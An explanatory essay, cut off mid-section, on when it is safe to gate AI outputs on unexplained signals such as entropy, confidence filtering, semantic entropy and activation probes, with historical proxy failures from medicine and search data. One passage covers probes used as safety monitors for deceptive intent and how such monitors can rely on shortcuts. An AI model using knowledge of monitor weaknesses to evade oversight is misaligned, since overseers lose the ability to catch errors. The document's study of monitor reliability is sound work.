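# When it is safe to rely on a signal that correlates with good outputs but has no explanation

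## What these signals are and what it means to let one decide

While an AI system runs, engineers can compute numbers from its inner workings or its outputs. For a language model, they can measure how evenly it spreads probability over the words it could write next, or how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. For an image generator, they can measure guidance magnitude, which is how much the prompt changes the model's predictions. Some of these numbers correlate with whether the output is correct or safe, and they cost little compared with human review, so they are tempting as automatic filters. For many of them, nobody can fully explain the correlation. The practical problem is deciding when it is safe to rely on such a number anyway.

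Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a language model that, when asked what the drug targets, sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation, under identical instructions. Suppose a hospital's system asks the model this question ten times in the background and gets G12C six times and G12D four times. The system measures how scattered the answers are, using a formula given further down, and gets 0.67. This is above the limit of 0.5 that the operators set months earlier, so the doctor sees a note that no reliable answer is available. If all ten answers had been identical, the number would have been 0 and the doctor would have seen the answer, even if it was wrong.

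The number in this case is a *signal*, something computed while a system runs that correlates with whether its output is good or safe. The *target* is what the operators care about, here whether the answer is correct. They can't measure the target on the spot, so they measure a *proxy* instead. The *gate* is the rule that uses the signal to decide whether to let an output through, hold it back or send it for another check. The *threshold*, here 0.5, is the signal value at which the gate's decision changes. The target can also be harmlessness. For example, a chat service might score each incoming request and send everything above 0.9 to a human reviewer.

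A gate can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose operators test one on 1,000 answers that people have already marked, 800 right and 200 wrong, and it withholds 80 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones. The *false positive rate*, the share of good cases wrongly flagged, is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The *false negative rate*, the share of bad cases missed, is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Users see 770 answers, so the gate's *coverage*, the share of answers shown, is 77%. Of those 770, 50 are wrong, so the *selective risk*, the error rate among answers shown, is 6.5%, compared with 20% without the gate. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Marked answers set aside to choose the threshold and estimate its error rate are called a *calibration set*.

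Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here "positive" means a wrong answer, because the gate is meant to catch wrong answers. If three wrong answers have signal values of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0, there are nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher value in every pair except 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so even a good one doesn't show how many wrong answers get past a particular threshold.

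These figures describe only the cases they were measured on. The 1,000 marked answers may have been to trivia questions, while the users are doctors. Such a difference between the cases used to test a signal and the cases it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. Suppose the model gets half of the doctors' questions wrong and the gate keeps the same two error rates. Out of 1,000 answers, the gate shows 450 right and 125 wrong, so the selective risk rises from 6.5% to 22%. The gate's error rates can change too, which can make the result worse.

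The operators' 1,000 answers give them a *track record*, which is a measure of how well a signal has worked on past cases without an account of why it works. An *explanation* is an account of what produces the correlation, specific enough to let someone predict where the correlation would fail. Some signals come with much more explanation than others, and the differences start with how each signal is computed.

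### Token entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how evenly it spreads that probability. At position $i$, with $P_i(j)$ as the probability of token $j$,

$$H_i = -\sum_j P_i(j)\,\log P_i(j).$$

Suppose a model has already written "The capital of France is" and now gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. With natural logarithms, "Paris" contributes 0.97 × 0.030 = 0.03 and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, for a total entropy of 0.17. At the start of the answer, the model might instead give probabilities of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It" (as in "It's Paris"), 0.2 to "The" and 0.1 to "France's". The four terms are then 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum of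 1.39 for four tokens. All four openings lead to Paris, so the uncertainty is about phrasing, but the formula doesn't distinguish this from uncertainty about the fact.

So there is a partial explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models, which have had only next-token training, are calibrated at the level of tokens, meaning that a token given a 70% probability is the right continuation about 70% of the time. When one token carries the whole answer, like the letter in a multiple-choice question, high entropy means the model is uncertain about the answer. In free text the link between entropy and uncertainty about the answer is weaker, and it may disappear after further training.

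How well a signal tracks correct answers can vary widely from one task to another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a comparison covering eight open-weight models, five benchmarks and 74,944 sampled answers. Within a single model, the AUROC of entropy at the answer tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the benchmark. An operator who had tested that model only on the most favourable benchmark would have seen a decent track record, even though the signal did worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on at least one other benchmark.

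### Mean log-likelihood

Entropy looks at all the tokens a model could have written. Log-likelihood looks at the ones it did write. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens $N$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s_i$ the token at position $i$ and $s_{<i}$ everything before it. Values nearer 0 mean that the model found its own answer more probable. This is the most common form of *confidence*, a score of how strongly a model favours its own output. (Perplexity, which turns up in many comparisons, is the same quantity with the sign changed and then exponentiated.)

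Without dividing by $N$, the number of tokens, every long answer looks doubtful simply because it is long. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a summed log-probability of −1.02, and a ten-token answer with 0.9 at every step has −1.05. The sums are almost equal, but the mean is much higher for the longer answer, at −0.11 against −0.34. Dividing by $N$ amounts to assuming that uncertainty is unrelated to length. The division stays in the formula because it has tended to work, although Farquhar and colleagues, who use it, say it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".

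The same signal can also count for or against an answer depending on how the model is run. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, using the same parameters in both modes. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict whether its answers were correct. The log-probability at the answer had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off, so higher confidence counted in favour of the answer, but a weight of −0.176 with reasoning on, so higher confidence counted against it. I would not claim more than that, because each weight depends on the other five signals in the fit, and in the 32B version of the model the weight was negative in both modes.

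Althoubi suggests that the reasoning determines the answer before the model generates the answer token, so the token's probability reflects how strongly the reasoning commits the model to that answer and no longer how likely the answer is to be right. If so, the same formula measures different things in the two modes.

### DeepConf: filtering and early stopping by confidence

Models that reason at length invite a different use of confidence. A common way to improve them is majority voting: the system samples many reasoning traces for one question and takes the most frequent final answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, add a gate that throws out low-confidence traces before the vote. They call the method DeepConf. Its basic quantity is a token confidence,

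$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

taken over the $k$ most probable tokens at position $i$, with $k = 20$.

High values of $C_i$ mean confidence, although the minus sign makes it look like a measure of doubt. With $k = 4$, the peaked distribution from the Paris example (one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01) scores 3.46, and the flat one scores 1.51. Nearly all of the 3.46 comes from the three improbable tokens, because the logarithms of their probabilities are large in magnitude. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) point out in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* that $C_i$ measures how peaked the distribution is, regardless of which token the model chose. If the model had sampled one of the 1% tokens, the score would still be 3.46.

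One token's confidence is not very informative, so DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window, typically the last 2,048 tokens, to get the *group confidence*. A trace's score can be its lowest group confidence, the mean of the lowest tenth of its group confidences, or the average confidence over its final 2,048 tokens ("tail confidence"). The offline version finishes all the traces, usually 512, keeps the top 10% or the top 90% by score, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The online version saves computation by stopping some traces early. It runs 16 traces to the end, sets a threshold at the level that the top 10% (or 90%) of them reach, and cuts off any later trace as soon as its group confidence falls below that threshold. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote.

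This threshold comes from the model's other attempts at the same question, without using marked answers, and the user always gets a reply. The results are therefore evidence about choosing among candidates, but only indirect evidence about deciding whether to show an answer at all.

Fu and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on four sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025). They also tested most of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives offline accuracy in percent with 512 traces for some of the best and worst cases.

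| Model and test | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence | Top 10% by mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 80.3 |

The method's two best-known figures, both for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, come from different modes. The offline mode reached 99.9% accuracy, but it runs every trace to the end and so saves no tokens. The online mode used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting, with an accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1%. Across models and tests, the strict online setting used roughly 43% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting and mostly matched or beat its accuracy, though Qwen3-8B lost 4.4 percentage points on AIME 2025. The lenient setting used 16% to 59%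 fewer tokens, with about the same accuracy as majority voting.

Over 23 pairs of model and test, the best variant of the strict filter raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%, but individual results varied. On the 20 mathematics pairs, the strict filter using lowest-window scores raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in eight, by up to 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues put the losses down to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. That is surely right as a description, but it is little help in predicting where the filter will fail. For example, as the filter tightened from the top 90% of traces to 75, 50, 25 and 10%, Qwen3-8B's best accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 82.1% to 82.2, 84.9, 86.9 and 86.7%. On AIME 2025, the next year's edition of the same contest, it went from 82.7% to 81.8, 79.5, 79.4 and 77.9%. Keeping only the top scorers also puts *selection pressure* on the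 signal, meaning that it favours traces that score well without being good, and a stricter filter increases this pressure.

The sizes of both the gains and the losses call for caution because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, as does the HMMT set. The increase from 97.0 to 99.9 amounts to less than one problem, and the worst loss in the table is about four. The 64 repeat runs behind each figure redraw traces from a fixed pool for the same problems, so they make the estimate for those 30 problems more precise but provide no information about performance on new ones.

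The improvement does seem to come from the filtering. Weighting the votes by mean confidence without discarding any left the average at 83.0%, the same as a plain majority vote. Althoubi found the same with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests, and the weighted and unweighted votes agreed 98.5% of the time. That study did not try filtering.

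According to the DeepConf paper, confidence separates good traces from bad ones because a run of hesitant tokens such as "wait" and "think again" marks a breakdown in the reasoning, which then leads to errors. Some evidence suggests that it matters where in the trace confidence is measured. Confidence over the first tenth of a trace was useless as a filter. Using a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on the sequence of $C_i$ values alone, without the question or the text. It could tell right traces from wrong ones on three benchmarks, and did so best from stretches near the end. The evidence that hesitation explains the errors is weaker. When Althoubi counted hedging words in Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers, the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. But hard problems produce long answers, which contain more of every word, and after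 a correction for output length the AUROC fell to 0.474, no better than guessing.

### Semantic entropy

In the Paris example, entropy over tokens mixed uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about fact. Farquhar and colleagues published a three-step remedy in *Nature* in 2024. They tested it on models that are now several generations old, but many later papers still use it as a baseline.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in most of their experiments.
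2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and take the entropy over groups.

When the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for them. With $n$ samples, of which $n_c$ fall into group $c$,

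$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{n}\log\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

The sotorasib case had two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Their terms are about 0.31 and 0.37, and the unrounded values add up to 0.67, the score that stopped the answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" would all fall into one group, so the score would be 0.

Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the same samples. The models gave sentence-length answers to questions in trivia, general knowledge, biology and elementary mathematics. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford group behind the method, estimates that it takes around ten times as much computation as a plain answer. The grouping step also makes errors. When asked when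 a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as two meanings and reported uncertainty where there was none.

Small samples, by contrast, make the estimate too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the counting formula with ten samples underestimates the entropy that a hundred samples would give, because some meanings never turn up. If a model would give a different answer one time in ten, the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and the signal is then 0.

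Semantic entropy has the clearest explanation of all the signals here. A model that makes up an answer for no particular reason will make up a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations. The same explanation implies that the method must miss errors that the model repeats every time because it learned a common misconception or because training rewarded something misleading. Wrong answers with low entropy are therefore a known and expected limitation of the method.

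This account treats scattered answers as suspect, but it doesn't explain why the amount of agreement should track the chance of being right when nobody trained the model for that. Nakkiran and colleagues explain part of the connection. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each question in a batch, and that answer is right on 60% of the questions. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true text. If we treat each question as a choice between the most common answer and everything else, the average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. But the improvement is easy only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about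 the capital of France, but not for a long calculation, because the result only emerges from the working.

They proved one link in this chain, that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. The other links rest on weaker theorems and on plausibility. Still, the account's predictions held up quite well in over 650 experiments. Base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, even small ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods were often overconfident, and writing out the reasoning made calibration worse on mathematics.

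Those two exceptions cover a large part of what companies deploy. Half of the models in the 2024 experiments, the LLaMA 2 Chat family, had been through reinforcement learning, so the theory doesn't cover them. Semantic entropy still ranked their answers about as well as it ranked those of the other families, which is possible because confidence can be too high on every answer and still put the answers in the right order. The signal has therefore worked on models where the theory doesn't explain why it should. The same is true of more recent reasoning models. Althoubi measured entropy over eight sampled answers and got AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight models, while in the same study the AUROCs for entropy at the answer tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803.

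### Linear probes

The signals so far use a model's outputs or its output probabilities. A probe reads its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products up and squashes the total into a score:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$ and $g$ is usually a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With three activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and $b = -0.5$, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6 and the score is 0.65. Real probes have thousands of weights. Nobody chooses them by hand. An engineer collects examples with labels, say 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, records the activations, and lets a standard fitting procedure find the weights that best separate the two piles.

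Researchers first used probes to study what information a network contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes later work that uses them as safety monitors, for instance to detect high-stakes conversations or signs of deceptive intent. Probes are attractive as monitors because they read activations the model has already computed, so they add almost no computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from the activations, which avoids the repeated sampling needed to measure it directly. The probe's score is then a proxy for semantic entropy, which is itself a proxy for correctness.

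According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not whether the model uses it. The probe may also have found a different property from the one its makers had in mind. If all the harmful requests in the training set came from one web forum, a probe could tell them from the harmless ones by the forum's style. The style would be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the target in the test data only because of how those data were gathered.

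*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two ways to test a probe. The first is a control task, in which researchers give words random labels, because a probe can do well by memorising individual words. If the probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success on the real ones shows very little. The second is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was relying on something along that direction, though neither test identifies what.

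### Degrees of being unexplained

Anyone can follow the arithmetic that produced the probe's 0.65, but we lack a reason why those weights should go with harmful requests. Signals differ in how much of this explanation is missing. One way to compare them is to ask what an engineer could have written down before looking at any labeled examples.

For semantic entropy, the engineer could write down nearly everything, including the formula, the reason to expect it to work, and the kind of error it will miss. For token entropy and log-likelihood, the engineer could write the formula and a reason that holds when a single token carries the answer. For DeepConf, the engineer could write the general idea, but people compare settings such as the 2,048-token window and the choice between keeping 10% and 90% of the traces by trying them out, and the eight cases in which the strict filter did harm can't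 be identified from the idea alone. For a probe, the engineer could write almost nothing, since the labels determine the weights. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory of why linear readouts succeed in deep networks at all, a question that it says earlier probing work described but did not answer. Such a theory makes probes in general less puzzling, but an operator could not use it to learn what one particular set of weights responds to.

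A signal that is better understood is not necessarily more accurate. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares several of these signals on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.676, perplexity 0.731, token entropy 0.739 and a linear probe 0.894. In the 2024 study, which used short answers, semantic entropy did better than a simple probe on the model's final layer, with 0.790 against 0.687. That probe did especially badly on question sets other than the one it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim, so its weak results on long passages are roughly what we would expect. The probe's strong results on long answers have no comparable explanation, which makes it harder to predict which texts it would fail on.

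## Signals that failed when conditions changed, and some that held

Doctors, epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers have relied on proxies without knowing where they would fail. Some proxies failed badly when conditions changed, and a few kept working. In the best-documented cases, we can work out what changed and which test would have revealed the problem.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

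After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that come too early. In the 1980s cardiologists treated the suppression of these beats as a proxy for survival (a *surrogate endpoint*, in medical terms). According to *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), an essay by a cardiologist at the US National Institutes of Health, a large body of research had found that heart-attack survivors with many extra beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for drugs that suppressed the beats.

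There was also a plausible mechanism. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's summary of it. An early beat contracts the left ventricle before it has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and such beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that soon kills. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the existing data on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the harm that followed.

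Researchers had found the correlation by observing patients. Doctors then used the extra beats differently, as something to suppress with drugs. Such a drug may also affect a damaged heart in other ways.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives, although many doctors thought such a trial unethical because the benefit seemed obvious. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats subsided to a drug or a placebo. Everyone who stayed on a drug had therefore already shown the response that was supposed to indicate benefit. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final figures as 63 deaths among 755 patients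 on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

A randomised trial revealed this by counting deaths instead of beats. The data on 3,000 earlier patients were a poor substitute, because some heart patients die regardless of treatment, and without a placebo group it is hard to tell how many deaths the drug caused. The beats also did not meet the Prentice criterion, which requires a proxy to capture a treatment's whole effect on the target.

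Philosophers disagree about how far the mechanism was to blame. Howick uses the case to argue against relying on mechanisms when the physiology is complex and poorly understood. Bennett Holman, whose account Leefmann adopts, replies that the experts never agreed on what the mechanism implied. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats set off sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Holman says drug companies helped shape the conference that accepted suppression as good enough for approving drugs, and that their marketing then made the question look settled. If he is right, the doctors went wrong partly because they overestimated the support for the mechanism.

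A negative result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors extended CAST's findings to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The official figure, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), takes one to two weeks to appear, while Google's took about a day. Google's engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that together gave the best fit. They then tested the estimates on 42 later weeks, and the correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across nine regions.

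There were reasons to doubt this strong track record. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points, many searches would fit by coincidence, or because they rise in winter for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high school basketball were in the top 100. The 42 weeks were also a weak test because they covered one more ordinary flu season.

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States, out of season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 during its first wave. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms, made up 48% of the search volume in the model, and people made fewer of these searches than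 the number of flu-like cases would have suggested. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the first wave by adding up the percentage points by which the share of medical visits for flu-like illness exceeded its usual level each week. The total was 10.3 in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's, so the model missed about 97% of the wave.

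Google rebuilt the model that September using about 160 searches and data from the pandemic. The new version matched the first wave well in retrospect, but later erred in the opposite direction by overestimating flu. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that 10.6% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the true figure was 6.1%. The correlation for that season was still high, with an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.90. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that is exactly double the truth every week correlates perfectly with it. Anyone using that estimate with a fixed threshold would still get repeated false alarms.

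Nobody has established why the second version ran high, but changes to Google's search engine are a likely cause. In 2011 and 2012, Google began suggesting related searches and listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have led people to make flu-related searches whether or not they had the flu. The model's errors correlated with searches for flu treatments and for the difference between flu and a cold.

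No test on data from 2003 to 2007 could have shown how Google's model would behave in a pandemic, because those years didn't contain one. The later failure would have been easy to catch by comparing each estimate with the CDC's figure when it arrived. From August 2011, Google's estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, eight overestimates in a row would have a probability of 1 in 256, so a weekly check could have revealed the problem within about two months. Comparing the model with a simple alternative would also have helped. Projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward gave a mean error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's model, and combining the two reduced it to 0.23.

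The best defence of Google Flu Trends is based on that combination. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each week's estimate with a model that used the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. This cut the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts for the following weeks in nearly all regions. The searches contained useful information about flu, and the large errors came from using them without correction.

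### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

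Researchers in Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the CDC's and leaving out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The AUROC fell to 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, a false negative rate of 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, but only 12% of them involved sepsis, and its false positive rate was 17%. In 660 of the 843 sepsis cases it did catch, the patient got timely antibiotics anyway, so the model added a possible benefit in only 183 cases, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

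The two sets of results differ because they are based on different measurements. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

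The model's score could also reflect doctors' suspicions, because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and these orders go into the records used by the model. A high score may then mean little more than that a doctor is already worried. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives 0.53 for predictions made before a blood-culture order, and includes Epic's reply that other organisations have published evidence of benefits to patients. An alert can still help if it speeds up treatment that a doctor was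 already considering, so the model could benefit patients despite a poor AUROC before recognition.

Scoring only the predictions made before any clinician acts would have caught the problem. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, passes this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis lowered the range only to 0.80 to 0.90. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients.

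The threshold still didn't carry over between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% if it had used Emory's. Measured performance also depended on the unit counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

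### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

An image classifier can pick up where a patient was, much as the sepsis model picked up what doctors did. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health. The network's score served as a proxy for pneumonia. On new X-rays from the same two places, it had an AUROC of 0.931, which by itself would have looked like good evidence for using it.

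The researchers then tested the network on X-rays from Indiana University, where its AUROC was 0.815. That estimate is rough because the Indiana set contained only about 40 cases of pneumonia, but other checks suggested that the network was using a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, so a network that could tell the two sources apart could use that difference to help predict the diagnosis without using any information from the lungs. A network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the images, partly because of details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

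A classifier could score well on the combined test set just by recognizing where each image came from, because about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the healthy cases came from the NIH. If it gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, it would correctly rank a random pair of one pneumonia case and one healthy case with probability 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same place, so the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC would be 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, without using any signs of pneumonia. Random guessing gives 0.5, so this shortcut alone covers most of the gap between guessing and 0.931.

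Two easy tests would have exposed the shortcut before use. One is to try the network at a hospital that supplied no training data, as the researchers did. The other is to compute the AUROC of predictions based only on the hospital's name and compare it with the network's. Testing on randomly held-out images from the same hospitals would not have exposed the shortcut, because it works on those images too.

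### Image likelihood

Some image generators can compute the probability they assign to an image. This likelihood is the image version of the log-likelihood used as a confidence score for text, and it seemed like a natural way to flag unfamiliar inputs. The support for using it this way was mostly theoretical. Training raises the probability of the training images, and total probability is fixed, so unfamiliar images should score lower.

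In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than it gave new photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers usually report image likelihood as the number of bits needed per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits and the new animals and vehicles needed 3.46. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets and other types of model.

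The proposed explanation is that the house-number images have similar average colours but less variation. Suppose a model represents each colour value by a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and this is exactly right for the training images. Their average log-likelihood per value is −1.42. Images whose values have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5 average −1.04, because their values stay closer to the peak of the curve. The difference of 0.375 per value adds up to more than 1,100 over a whole image. Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can therefore assign higher likelihood to images unlike any in that data.

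Later work made the explanation more general. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that likelihood largely follows how simple an image is, as measured by how small an ordinary compression program can make its file. Subtracting this effect made the signal useful again in many cases. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead corrected for the image's background, which raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

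Because the AUROC is 0.089, reversing the signal to treat high likelihood as suspicious would work for this pair of datasets, but it would fail for others. A model trained on house numbers correctly gives animals and vehicles a lower likelihood, so reversing the signal there would break a working gate. The explanation makes this predictable, because the result depends on which set of images is simpler. Testing on a few unrelated datasets, or even on plain grey squares, would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

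### Viral load in HIV treatment

At first, viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, had the same kind of evidence behind it as the extra heartbeats. *Plasma viral load and CD4+ lymphocytes as prognostic markers of HIV-1 infection* (Mellors, Muñoz and colleagues, 1997) followed 1,604 men and found that 80% of those with the highest viral loads developed AIDS within six years, compared with 5% of those with the lowest. Doctors then began to treat this proxy too, giving drugs to lower it.

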